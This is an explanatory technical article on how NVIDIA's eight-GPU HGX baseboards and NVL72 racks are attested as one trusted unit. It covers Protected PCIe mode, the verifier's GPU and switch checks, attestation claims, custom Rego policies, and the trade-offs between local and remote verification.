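# Attesting an eight-GPU baseboard or NVL72 rack as a single trusted unit

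## What does it mean to attest several chips as one unit?

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of what hardware it contains and what software it is running. An attestation is a device's signed report of its identity, firmware and settings, which someone else checks before trusting the device. People who rent computers they will never see need it most. Without it, a hospital that sends patient records to a cloud company's server, or an AI developer that loads a valuable model onto one, must rely mostly on the company's word.

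Large AI models run on many graphics processing units (GPUs) at once, which makes attestation harder. NVIDIA sells GPUs in groups, such as eight on one circuit board or 72 in one rack, connected by switch chips so that they can work together almost like one GPU. The customer depends on every chip in the machine and on the connections between them. Attesting the machine as one unit means getting a single result that covers all the chips and their connections.

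### When the operator is the adversary

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read and change the memory of each of them. So can an administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that the CPU protects from all three. It runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware isolation that keeps the machine's operator from reading or altering code and data in use. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each confidential VM's memory under a separate temporary key, so reading that memory from outside yields nothing useful.

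This protection covers only the CPU and its private memory. A GPU has to hold its code and data unencrypted while it computes, so the customer has to extend the trust boundary (the set of components that may see unencrypted data) to include it. NVIDIA has supported this since its Hopper generation of GPUs, such as the H100. The confidential VM and the GPU agree on keys and use them to encrypt the customer's data as it travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices in a server.

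*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor. Under this threat model, the adversary can also tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, move GPUs from one confidential VM to another, or remove them from the machine. The model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the memory inside. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), excludes the same attacks. Excluding denial of service means that the operator of a multi-GPU machine can always take a GPU away, and attestation can at most let the customer notice.

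### Attesting one GPU

The GPU produces evidence, and a verifier, which is software or an online service, checks it. A relying party then acts on the verifier's result, for example by releasing a decryption key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines these roles, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334 to give the field a common vocabulary. According to its *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA supplies both verifier software that the customer runs locally and a hosted verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).

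For a Hopper GPU the procedure runs like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for it. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.
2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory runs first. The firmware then loads in stages, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each stage before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware, which means that it computes a cryptographic hash of it. From the fused secret and these measurements it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, so a change in the measured firmware leads to a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
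3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier throws that certificate away and uses its own copy. It also queries an NVIDIA service to learn whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
4. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a report that includes the nonce and carries a signature from the attestation key. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a report from a healthy GPU and replay it later. The report holds 64 measurement records, along with data that identifies the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware.
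5. The verifier downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for the driver and another for the firmware. A RIM is the manufacturer's signed list of the measurements that approved firmware and drivers should produce. The verifier checks the signatures on both manifests and then compares the report with them, record by record. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
6. The relying party decides what to do with the result. If it is satisfied, it can release its key, and the user can switch the GPU to the ready state, a setting that the driver requires before it accepts work.

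The comparison with the manifests is necessary even though the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A signature shows only that NVIDIA released the firmware at some point, so an old version with a known vulnerability can still have a valid one. A signature on the code also doesn't show how the device is configured. The verifier's result therefore contains more than a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed claims for each GPU in the current format, including whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging facilities were enabled.

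Most of the public detail about this sequence comes from a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA keeps the GPU's firmware closed, so they worked from driver code, patents and intercepted messages, and some of their account of what happens inside the chip is inference. Their server had eight H100s, but they gave their confidential VM only one because the server's confidential mode did not yet support multiple GPUs.

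Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a machine, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. This distinction becomes important with more than one chip. A verifier can establish that seven of eight GPUs passed, but the relying party decides whether seven is enough by applying its own policy to the verifier's result.

Even a confidential machine with only one GPU has more than one part to attest, because the GPU's report does not cover the confidential VM. The VM needs a separate attestation rooted in the CPU. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own service for the CPU side and NRAS for the GPU.

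### The baseboard and the rack

NVLink is NVIDIA's link between GPUs, and an NVSwitch is a chip that connects these links so that any GPU can exchange data with any other. The HGX baseboard carries eight GPUs and their NVSwitches in one server. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software configures the switches and controls which GPUs can reach each other. According to NVIDIA's guide to the software, the Hopper baseboard has four switches. Each GPU has 18 links, with four going to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. All twelve chips appear to the host server as ordinary PCIe devices.

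The NVL72 rack extends this design to a whole cabinet. According to NVIDIA, one NVLink network can join 72 GPUs in the rack, compared with at most eight on a Hopper baseboard. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays for the GB200 version, which uses GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Each compute tray has two Grace CPUs and four GPUs, and each switch tray has two NVSwitch chips. A backplane of copper cables connects the trays. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* gives the same counts for the later GB300 version and adds that each GPU has 18 links, one to every switch chip in the rack. The 72 GPUs therefore need 1,296 switch ports, which the 18 switch chips provide with 72 ports each.

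| | Hopper baseboard (HGX H100) | NVL72 rack (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 72 |
| NVSwitch chips | 4 | 18, in 9 switch trays |
| CPUs | none on the board; the host server has its own | 36, in 18 compute trays |
| Computers that host the GPUs | 1 server | 18 compute trays, each with its own operating system |

For attestation, the last row probably matters more than the growth from 12 GPUs and switches to 90. One operating system can access every chip on a baseboard. In the rack, each operating system has its own four GPUs and reaches the other 68 only through the switches, which sit in separate trays and run separate software.

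### Why eight valid reports are not enough

Even if a verifier receives eight fresh GPU reports from genuine H100s, and all of them match the manifests, the customer could still have a bad machine.

Five of the GPUs might sit in the customer's server and three in another, with a hostile host relaying messages between them. A nonce shows only that a report is recent, so it would not reveal where each GPU is. This scenario is plausible because the threat model already lets the adversary detach GPUs and move them between confidential VMs.

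Even if all eight GPUs are on the right board, one of the four switches could be running altered firmware that copies the traffic. Each GPU's report contains only measurements from that GPU, so the switches remain unchecked even when all eight reports are flawless. This gap is serious on Hopper because Protected PCIe, the mode that gives a whole baseboard to one confidential VM, doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs.

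The number of reports can also be misleading. If the operator withholds one GPU from an eight-GPU board, a verifier that checks only the reports it receives will find that all seven pass. An extra GPU causes the reverse problem. Suppose eight GPUs belong to a larger network, and the switches also let a ninth GPU that someone else controls reach them. The eight reports will look the same as they would without it, and the customer won't have requested a report from the ninth GPU because they didn't know about it.

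So a claim that several chips form one trustworthy unit needs three proofs:

- Every part is genuine and correctly configured, and this includes the switches.
- The parts connect to one another, in this machine.
- No part is missing, and nobody has added one.

Repeating single-GPU attestation for each chip proves that the parts are genuine, as long as the switches can produce reports too, but it doesn't provide the other proofs. Manifests don't fill the gap, because each one covers a single kind of component. The sample entries from NVIDIA's manifest service on the IETF's wiki are for a GPU driver, GPU firmware, network card firmware and switch firmware. None of them specifies that a Hopper baseboard should have eight GPUs and four switches, or which links should run between them, so the expected layout has to come from somewhere else. On the baseboard, NVIDIA's software has a topology check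 that tests whether the attested GPUs and switches are connected to one another as expected.

### The composite device

RFC 9334 calls a machine of this sort a composite device, which it defines as an entity made up of several sub-entities, where a verifier has to appraise all of them to determine whether the whole is trustworthy. Its example is a large network router with a chassis and several slots. Each slot collects evidence about itself, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. The main slot is called the lead attester because it gathers the other slots' evidence and passes it on. Only the main slot can produce evidence about the layout of the whole device.

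A baseboard fits this description fairly well. One computer can reach all twelve chips, so a confidential VM that holds the entire board is a natural lead attester. The rack looks more like another of their examples, in which several routers operate as one logical router. The operator typically designates one router as the main one, and the verifier appraises the others with that router's help. Any of the 18 computers in an NVL72 rack could take that role, and nothing in the hardware layout singles one out.

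*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition further and arrives at nearly the same three proofs. In one arrangement it describes, the verifier of the whole device has to consider whether a verifier it trusts has assessed each component, whether the component is appropriately connected, and whether the number of components is appropriate. The right number depends on what each part is for. For example, a car with three wheels is not trustworthy, but one with five may be fine if the extra wheel is in the holder for the spare. The taxonomy also distinguishes the verifier that examines a component from the verifier that examines how the components fit together, which may be a different service. It is an unfinished draft, which Richardson and colleagues moved to an IETF wiki in August 2026, so it is better evidence of how specialists think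 about the problem than of any settled standard.

Another 2026 draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, comes closer to NVIDIA's products. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for the attestation results of a confidential VM together with one or more GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The relying party should release its secrets only if the verifier has found every component trustworthy and bound to the others. An optional field records whether the components are provably bound, and "unknown" is a permitted value. The set of components also has to stay fixed, because the result describes the machine only at the moment the verifier gathered the evidence and no longer holds if someone plugs in another GPU afterwards.

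Kostal and colleagues also assume in the draft that each GPU keeps the secrets it receives to itself rather than sharing them with other GPUs over NVLink. This makes the problem much simpler, since the switches no longer matter. But it also rules out the main reason to buy a baseboard or an NVL72 rack, which is to spread one model over many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

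## Why does Protected PCIe treat eight GPUs and four switches as one unit?

Hopper GPUs have two confidential modes for customers' workloads. The ordinary mode keeps NVLink and the NVSwitches outside the trust boundary, so the customer's data must never cross them in plain text. Protected PCIe (PPCIe), which NVIDIA added later, lets the GPUs exchange plain text through the switches, because encrypting that traffic slows a Hopper GPU down. Anyone who controls a switch could then read the data, so one confidential VM must hold all eight GPUs and all four switches. Most of the mode's rules follow from this risk.

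### The cost of encrypting NVLink on Hopper

A GPU in the ordinary mode keeps the customer's data in a protected region of its memory, and a hardware firewall stops other GPUs from reading that region over NVLink. An application can move data out of the region only through the copy engine, a part of the GPU that transfers blocks of data and can encrypt them on the way. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to PPCIe, when GPUs work together, the sending GPU's copy engine therefore has to encrypt everything before it crosses NVLink, and the receiving GPU's copy engine has to decrypt it.

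Without encryption, one GPU can read or write another's memory directly in the middle of a calculation. This matters for large models because developers often split each layer across several GPUs, which have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A small delay at every exchange adds up over many layers. NVIDIA's introduction says only that performance may drop for some workloads, not by how much.

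In practice, NVIDIA's customers can't choose the slow route through the host. In its August release notes for driver version 580, NVIDIA (2025) allows only one GPU per confidential VM in the ordinary mode and rules out communication between GPUs, a restriction it calls temporary. For now, a Hopper customer can have one GPU without NVLink or eight GPUs with unencrypted NVLink traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an independent study of performance and cost, also describes NVLink traffic between H100s as unprotected and says that secure communication between them has to go through the host. A customer whose model fits on one GPU is therefore probably better off with the ordinary mode, which leaves the switches out of the trust boundary.

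### Twelve devices in one confidential VM

When NVIDIA announced that PPCIe was generally available, it said that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance and that attestation now measured the switches as well as the GPUs. Removing the encryption makes it necessary to measure the switches. If NVLink traffic were encrypted, a switch with altered firmware could only drop or garble messages, causing denial of service. In PPCIe, the same switch could copy the customer's data, or change it with no cryptographic check to detect the change.

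NVLink traffic is unencrypted, which also makes it hard to share a baseboard. Suppose the operator gave four GPUs to a hospital and the other four to another customer, with both groups sharing the same four switches. The hospital would have to trust whoever controlled the switches' settings, whether that was the operator or the other customer. An operator with that control could open a path from the hospital's GPUs to one of its own.

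NVIDIA avoids this problem by forbidding the arrangement. According to its introduction, the GPUs must either all be in the ordinary mode, where each can go to a different confidential VM, or all be in PPCIe mode, where they all go to the same one. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* adds that this VM has exclusive use of the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell GPUs, describes the Hopper design as treating the fabric (the links and switches together) as private to one tenant. The fabric is not encrypted, so its privacy depends entirely on who holds the devices.

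The customer therefore has to run the switches too. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* lists a switch driver and Fabric Manager among the software the customer needs. Fabric Manager runs inside the confidential VM, so the hypervisor can't alter the program that configures the switches.

In a January 2026 forum post, *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a user described putting eight GPUs and four switches into PPCIe mode and passing them to a VM on Intel TDX. The VM detected all four switches but failed to initialize any of them, and Fabric Manager then logged an error because it couldn't query them. The person running the VM had to deal with this fault, which the operator could have handled on a machine without PPCIe.

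The operator still chooses the mode. In setup instructions from the server maker Lenovo, the host's administrator runs one command to turn off the ordinary mode on every NVIDIA device and another to turn on PPCIe, resetting each device both times. The customer can't rely on the administrator's claim that the mode is set, so attestation has to confirm it on every GPU and switch, as the next section describes. Google Cloud's attestation software treats the twelve devices as one object, with a single data type for "Eight Hopper GPUs with Four NVSwitch Passthrough". Passthrough means that the host assigns whole physical devices directly to a VM.

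### Following one tensor

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as part of a medical scan or the output of one layer of a model. Suppose the confidential VM sends a tensor to GPU 0, which passes it to GPU 5. The steps up to GPU 0 follow Nertney and Mandakolathur's account.

1. The tensor starts in the VM's private memory. The CPU encrypts this memory, so software inside the VM can read the tensor and the hypervisor can't.
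2. The GPU has no access to the VM's private memory either. Software in the VM therefore encrypts the tensor under a key that it shares with GPU 0 and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the host can also read. The host finds nothing useful there.
3. GPU 0's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe and decrypts it. An attacker who attached a bus analyzer to the PCIe connection would record only ciphertext.
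4. The tensor is now in plain text in GPU 0's memory, which the H100 doesn't encrypt. Firewalls in the GPU keep the host out. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the GPU's package, which is outside the threat model.
5. GPU 0 sends the tensor over NVLink in plain text to a switch, which forwards it to GPU 5. The hypervisor still can't see it, because the data doesn't pass through the host. But altered firmware on the switch could read or change the tensor, and a device attached to the NVLink wiring could read it as well. GPU 0 has links to all four switches, so the customer has to trust all of them.
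6. In GPU 5's memory the tensor has the same protection as it had in GPU 0's. If GPU 5 returns a result to the VM, its copy engine encrypts the result before it reaches PCIe.

The encryption on PCIe also protects against tampering. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver rejects the message if the tag doesn't match. Each message uses a new number, called an initialization vector (IV), so that identical tensors produce different ciphertexts. The sender and receiver each keep their own count of the messages, so a message that an attacker resends will fail the check. NVLink traffic in PPCIe has none of these protections.

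### What the mode supports

According to the August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA supports PPCIe only on air-cooled HGX systems in which a single VM receives eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches. NVIDIA's announcement lists the H100 and H200 versions of the board and requires a CPU with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The security model does not depend on how a server is cooled, so the restriction to air cooling may reflect which systems NVIDIA had tested.

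NVIDIA's 2026 *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture keep most of these restrictions. They still list PPCIe for the H100 and H200, and they require the operator to configure every GPU on the host for confidential computing. If a customer wants more than one GPU, every GPU on the host must go to a single VM. A customer who needs only three therefore has to take all eight, and the operator can't rent out the other five. The *Release Notes* don't repeat the air-cooling restriction, so it's unclear whether it still applies.

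PPCIe mode also limits how data can move. GPUs can communicate with one another over NVLink but not over PCIe, and NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL. In an operations guide from that autumn, NVIDIA (2025) writes that copies from one GPU to another through the host will fail, and rules out GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. So a GPU can't use GPUDirect RDMA to exchange data with another server, and the unit that PPCIe protects ends at the edge of the baseboard.

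The release notes describe two further problems with PCIe encryption. One is that PPCIe doesn't support key rotation, which means replacing an encryption key while the VM is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but PPCIe is an exception. An attacker with administrator access to the host can record the ciphertext and try to break it, and a cipher's margin of safety shrinks as more data is encrypted with one key. NVIDIA leaves customers to decide how much data is too much. To get new keys, they have to shut down the confidential VM and start it again.

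IVs can also run out. Using the same IV twice with one key would seriously weaken AES-GCM, so the GPU has to stop before it repeats one. Transfers between CPU and GPU then fail, and the application crashes. NVIDIA recommends rotating keys frequently in modes that support it and restarting the VM in modes that don't. PPCIe doesn't support key rotation, so its users have to restart the VM.

The release notes give the IV's length as 96 bits, but the part that counts messages must be much shorter, probably because the rest of each IV identifies the sender. A 96-bit counter would have about 8 × 10²⁸ values, and a GPU that made a billion transfers a second would need more than two trillion years to use them all.

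Stopping is the right response for security, since a crash exposes nothing. But it disrupts an AI service, which has to attest the machine again and reload its model after every restart. It makes sense for an operator who runs PPCIe for long periods to schedule restarts, both to renew the keys and to avoid an unplanned crash.

### Could someone tap NVLink?

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum suggested that someone with physical access to the server could read NVLink traffic if it is unencrypted. The reply says "That is correct," but lists some practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain an analyzer that can decode its signals. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board to attach one, which might disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, and the customer might notice.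 The reply calls PPCIe an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security" that NVIDIA made to meet customer demand.

These obstacles hinder the operator less than anyone else. A visiting technician with ten minutes alone with the server probably couldn't tap NVLink. The operator owns the board and can spend months on a tap before the first customer arrives, and a tap that works once will work on every later customer. The scarcity of NVLink analyzers is also a poor basis for a security guarantee, because the guarantee would then depend on who owns one. The reply's claim that they are harder to get than PCIe analyzers is only an assumption.

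The suggestion that customers might notice the tap is the least convincing. A competent attacker would design the tap to disturb the signal as little as possible. If errors did appear, the customer would have to distinguish them from ordinary hardware faults on a machine they can't inspect. Attestation wouldn't rule out a tap either, because all twelve devices could still pass if an attacker altered only the wiring between the chips.

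Whether this counts as a failure of PPCIe depends on what NVIDIA promised. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks as a goal of confidential computing. Their example is interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into a connection such as PCIe or the CPU's memory bus. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks but don't say which category an NVLink tap belongs to. The tap is an interposer on a connection between chips, which suggests that it should be in scope, but it is probably much harder to build than one for PCIe. Gu and colleagues' examples of excluded attacks involve opening a chip's package, which an NVLink tap on the board doesn't require. So NVIDIA seems neither to clearly cover the tap nor to clearly exclude it.

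The damage from an NVLink tap would also depend on the workload. When a customer serves a finished model, each GPU can receive its share of the weights over encrypted PCIe, and NVLink then carries mostly intermediate results. A tap would reveal information about users' prompts and the model's answers but might not capture the weights directly. Training is riskier because GPUs commonly exchange updates to the weights and sometimes the weights themselves.

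The reply therefore amounts to an estimate of what an attack would cost and doesn't rebut the objection. PPCIe still gives good protection against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or a rogue administrator who can't touch the hardware. Locked server rooms and vetted technicians make an attack by an outsider or a single employee less likely. None of this helps if the company that owns the server is willing to rebuild its own boards, and a customer with that worry should not send unencrypted data over Hopper's NVLink. NVIDIA changed the design in the next generation. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on its forum, Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed.

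## How does the verifier check every GPU and switch?

NVIDIA's PPCIe verifier is a program that checks all twelve chips on a Hopper baseboard. The customer runs it inside the confidential VM the board is assigned to. Version 1.x depends on NVIDIA's Python attestation software, which NVIDIA deprecated on March 15, 2026 and stopped supporting six months later, so that software no longer gets security fixes. Version 2.x uses the C++ software that replaced it. Both versions make the same checks in the same order, but only version 2.x lets customers supply their own rules for passing.

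### The order of the checks

NVIDIA's *Architecture* page for version 2.x describes this sequence:

1. The customer starts the program and chooses local or remote verification.
2. The program counts the GPUs and switches.
3. It runs a pre-check on each GPU and then on each switch, to make sure that they are configured for confidential computing.
4. It collects a signed report from each GPU, or loads reports that the customer saved earlier in a file.
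5. NVIDIA's local verification software or NRAS, depending on the customer's choice, checks the GPU reports.
6. If the GPUs pass, the program collects the switches' reports and sends them through the same kind of verification.
7. NVIDIA's software compares the results with a policy, a set of rules that defines an acceptable result.
8. If the switches pass too, the program runs the topology check.
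9. It works out the overall result, switches the GPUs to the ready state and shows the customer the outcome of each check.

The verifier has to check the topology after the other checks. The topology check relies on what the chips report about their connections, and a report is unreliable until the verifier has confirmed that a genuine chip signed it.

### NVIDIA's sample run

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes the output of a successful run on H100s. Its commands are for version 1.x, but they follow the order above.

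The output begins with the count, eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. The program counted the devices it found attached to the VM, and no chip has signed that count.

Next the program generates a 32-byte nonce and fetches information from GPUs 0 to 7 in turn. It prints a message that it has all the GPU evidence, then another that attestation succeeded. The success message covers all eight GPUs, and the results for each one go into a log file. The program then generates a second nonce for the four switches, which it lists by long identifiers instead of numbers, and again prints one success message for the group. The two nonces are unrelated, so they don't link the GPUs to the switches.

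Finally, the program reports that it has set the ready state and prints a table of five stages, all marked successful. The table below explains what each success means and which software determines it when the customer chooses remote verification.

| Stage | What success means | What decides it in remote mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU pre-checks | The GPUs are in PPCIe mode | The program in the VM |
| Switch pre-checks | The switches have the right configuration for it | The program in the VM |
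| GPU attestation | All eight GPU reports passed | NRAS |
| Switch attestation | All four switch reports passed | NRAS |
| Topology checks | The chips are connected as expected | The program in the VM |

So only two of the five verdicts come from outside the machine. The verifier program prints the other three, and anyone who could alter the program could make it print them. A customer who is logged in to the VM and knows what is running there can rely on them. A remote relying party, such as a server that holds the decryption key, needs further evidence. The CPU's separate attestation of the confidential VM can provide that evidence if it covers the verifier program.

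### What one GPU and one switch have to pass

The verifier records the outcome of each test as a claim, a named field in the result. These are the main ones for a GPU in the current format, version 3.0:

| Test | Claim |
|---|---|
| The report's certificates are valid and NVIDIA has not revoked them | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` |
| The certificate matches the firmware in the report | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` |
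| The signature on the report is correct | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` |
| The report contains the right nonce | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` |
| The signature on the driver's manifest is correct | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified` |
| The signature on the firmware's manifest is correct | `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified` |
| The measurements match the manifests | `measres` |
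| Secure boot is on | `secboot` |
| Debugging is off | `dbgstat` |

The first claim contains several smaller results. The verifier uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Each query has its own nonce, so an attacker can't replay an old "good" response after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. The verifier checks the manifests' certificates in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, the C++ software requires a "good" status and a matching nonce by default.

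The claims in NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* are nearly the same as the GPU claims, with "switch" in the name instead of "gpu". The main difference is that a switch has only a firmware manifest, while a GPU also has a driver manifest. So a switch's result doesn't cover the switch driver, and neither kind of result has a claim about Fabric Manager. The CPU's attestation of the confidential VM would have to cover the switch driver and Fabric Manager. A customer needs this check because even a genuine switch will forward data wherever its configuration sends it.

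PPCIe mode is missing from the claims too. NVIDIA lists claims for a GPU's model, firmware version, secure boot and debugging status, but none for its confidential mode. Its list for switches has none either. The pre-checks test the mode, but their result stays in the VM. The mode may affect one of the measurements, in which case a GPU in the wrong mode would fail the comparison with the manifests, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this in its descriptions of the claims. A relying party that sees only the claims therefore has to rely on the pre-checks, and so on the software in the VM, to know that the mode is correct.

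The version of the claims format also matters. NRAS has offered version 3.0 since April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. In version 2.0, the switch claims don't cover secure boot or debugging. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the 1.x verifier gives 2.0 as the default, so a customer who ran that verifier without changing the setting got no explicit confirmation that debugging was off on the switches. This omission is significant in PPCIe mode because the switches handle the customer's data in plain text.

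In the oldest format, NRAS listed which measurements didn't match, along with the expected and actual values. The newer formats have no such claim, so they show which GPU failed the comparison but not which of its 64 measurement records caused the failure.

### From twelve results to one verdict

NRAS returns its results in a format based on RFC 9711, the IETF's standard for attestation tokens, which are small signed documents. The response contains one token for the whole request and one for each device.

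The overall token has a true-or-false claim called `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` and a hash of the claims for each device. If someone replaced a failed GPU's token with one from a healthy GPU, the hash would no longer match. The device tokens have labels such as "gpu-0" and "switch-0", which follow the order of the reports in the request and don't identify particular chips. A customer who wants to know whether today's GPUs are the same as yesterday's should compare the `ueid` claim, which holds each device's identifier.

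A single failure makes the overall result false. Intel (2026), whose own service forwards NVIDIA's tokens, gives an example in which GPU-0 passes every test but GPU-1's measurements don't match its manifests. The overall result is false, and the claims for each GPU show where the problem is.

NVIDIA's *Attestation API V3* has separate addresses for GPU reports and switch reports, so NRAS gives a PPCIe customer one token with the overall result for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. The PPCIe verifier combines the two results in the VM, where it also adds the pre-checks and the topology check.

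"One unit" is therefore a weaker claim than the table of five successes suggests. A remote relying party can check NVIDIA's signature on the GPU result and on the switch result. To verify the board as a whole, it must either trust the program in the VM or combine the two results, test the connections and check the CPU's attestation itself.

Verifier software should treat a device missing from the results as a failure. Until October 2024, NRAS sometimes returned a GPU's error under the wrong label, such as "gpu3" instead of "gpu-3". A program that looked only under the expected labels and ignored gaps would have missed the error.

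### Customers with stricter rules

A GPU can pass all of NVIDIA's tests and still not meet a customer's own requirements. A bank might require firmware released after a certain date, even though NVIDIA still accepts older versions, or it might accept only GPUs whose identifiers it recorded when it signed the contract.

The 1.x verifier has no setting for this. NVIDIA describes its policy files as built in and not configurable, and no version 1.x option lets the user supply others. The bank can read the claims from the log or the NRAS tokens and apply its own rules afterwards, but by then the program has switched the GPUs to the ready state and the driver will accept work. It is therefore sensible to put the extra rules on the server that holds the bank's decryption key. If the firmware is too old, the server withholds the key, so the GPUs get no sensitive data to process.

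Leaving the rules entirely to NVIDIA is risky because NVIDIA sometimes changes them. Its manifests for pre-release drivers have certificates marked as "on hold". NRAS accepted these until December 2024, when NVIDIA changed the service so that customers have to ask for them explicitly. Before then, a customer might have been accepting a pre-release driver without knowing it. The 1.x verifier still has an option to allow certificates on hold, which a cautious customer should leave off.

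Version 2.x is more flexible. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for it lists an option for a policy file in Rego, a language for writing rules that software can evaluate. The policy receives a list of claims with one entry per device and must define a true-or-false rule called `nv_match`. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* has an example that requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off for every device. If a device passes NVIDIA's tests but breaks the customer's rules, the software returns a separate error code.

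Such a policy is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, a guide to the C++ software, has a sample policy that is meant to check that every GPU's measurements match, but the relevant line only mentions the `measres` claim and doesn't compare it with anything. In Rego, a line like this succeeds for any value except false, and the value for a failed comparison is the word "fail", so the rule would accept a GPU whose measurements didn't match. NVIDIA's software also makes its own comparison, so it would probably still catch the bad GPU, but the customer's rule would have added nothing. The line should require the value "success".

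The sample policies also don't detect missing devices. They check each device in the list but not how many there are, so even an empty list would pass. A customer who needs eight GPUs and four switches has to write a rule that counts them.

That rule also needs care because the same policy file probably has to work for both GPUs and switches. NVIDIA's command-line tool attests them in separate runs, but the 2.x verifier, which uses this tool, has a single policy option. If the file is shared, a policy that requires eight results would reject the four switches, as would NVIDIA's own samples, which require every device to be a GPU. The policy should check the device type first and then apply the right count. The guide also doesn't specify whether a customer's policy replaces the built-in rules or adds to them, so it's safest to include the basic tests again.

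### Local and remote verification

Version 1.x let customers choose between NRAS and local software separately for GPUs and switches, whereas version 2.x has one setting for both.

Local verification still depends on NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the software fetches the manifests from NVIDIA's manifest service and the certificates' revocation status from NVIDIA's OCSP server. The customer avoids sending the reports to NRAS and relying on its verdict. But NVIDIA made the chips, issued their certificates and wrote the manifests, so a customer who distrusts NVIDIA gains very little from local verification.

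| | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reports go | To NRAS | They stay with the customer |
| What compares them with the manifests | NRAS | The customer's copy of NVIDIA's software |
| Source of the manifests | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Source of the revocation status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Whose verdict the relying party accepts | NVIDIA's | That of whoever runs the software |

The machine's operator usually controls its network connection and could block either kind of verification, but that shouldn't produce a false pass. The operator can't forge NVIDIA's signature on a manifest, and can't replay an old OCSP answer because the query contains a nonce. If the software gets no answer, a policy that requires "good" will fail the device. Blocking the connection is then only denial of service, which the threat model excludes.

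This dependence is a problem for customers whose machines have no internet connection, as some governments and banks require. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for them, Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the manifests and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. If NVIDIA revokes a device's certificate after the revocation data was last copied, the device will presumably pass until the next update.

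NVIDIA recommends the remote method, under the title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label makes sense when the relying party is remote. An attacker who has taken over the VM being checked can change the verdict of local software running inside it, but can't forge a token with NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA also runs NRAS in an attested secure enclave to protect it from tampering.

The advantage mostly disappears if the relying party runs the local software on its own computer, which is possible with version 2.x because it can load reports from a file. The relying party chooses a nonce, the VM collects the chips' reports with that nonce and sends them over, and the relying party verifies them somewhere the operator can't reach. The software must be given the same nonce, or the reports will fail verification. This takes more work than using NRAS, but the relying party no longer has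 to trust a verdict from either the VM or NRAS. The machine that holds the GPUs must still handle the pre-checks and the ready state.

Remote verification also reduces privacy, because NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and the identity of each GPU. NVIDIA keeps this data for as long as it needs it for providing the service, security or troubleshooting. Local verification probably reduces this data collection without eliminating it, since a query about a chip's certificate can identify the chip.

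### Does Intel's batch cover the switches?

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can attest a confidential VM and its GPUs in one request. It relies on NRAS to check the GPU evidence, verifies the signature on the token that NRAS returns, and puts NVIDIA's claims in its own token alongside the claims about the VM.

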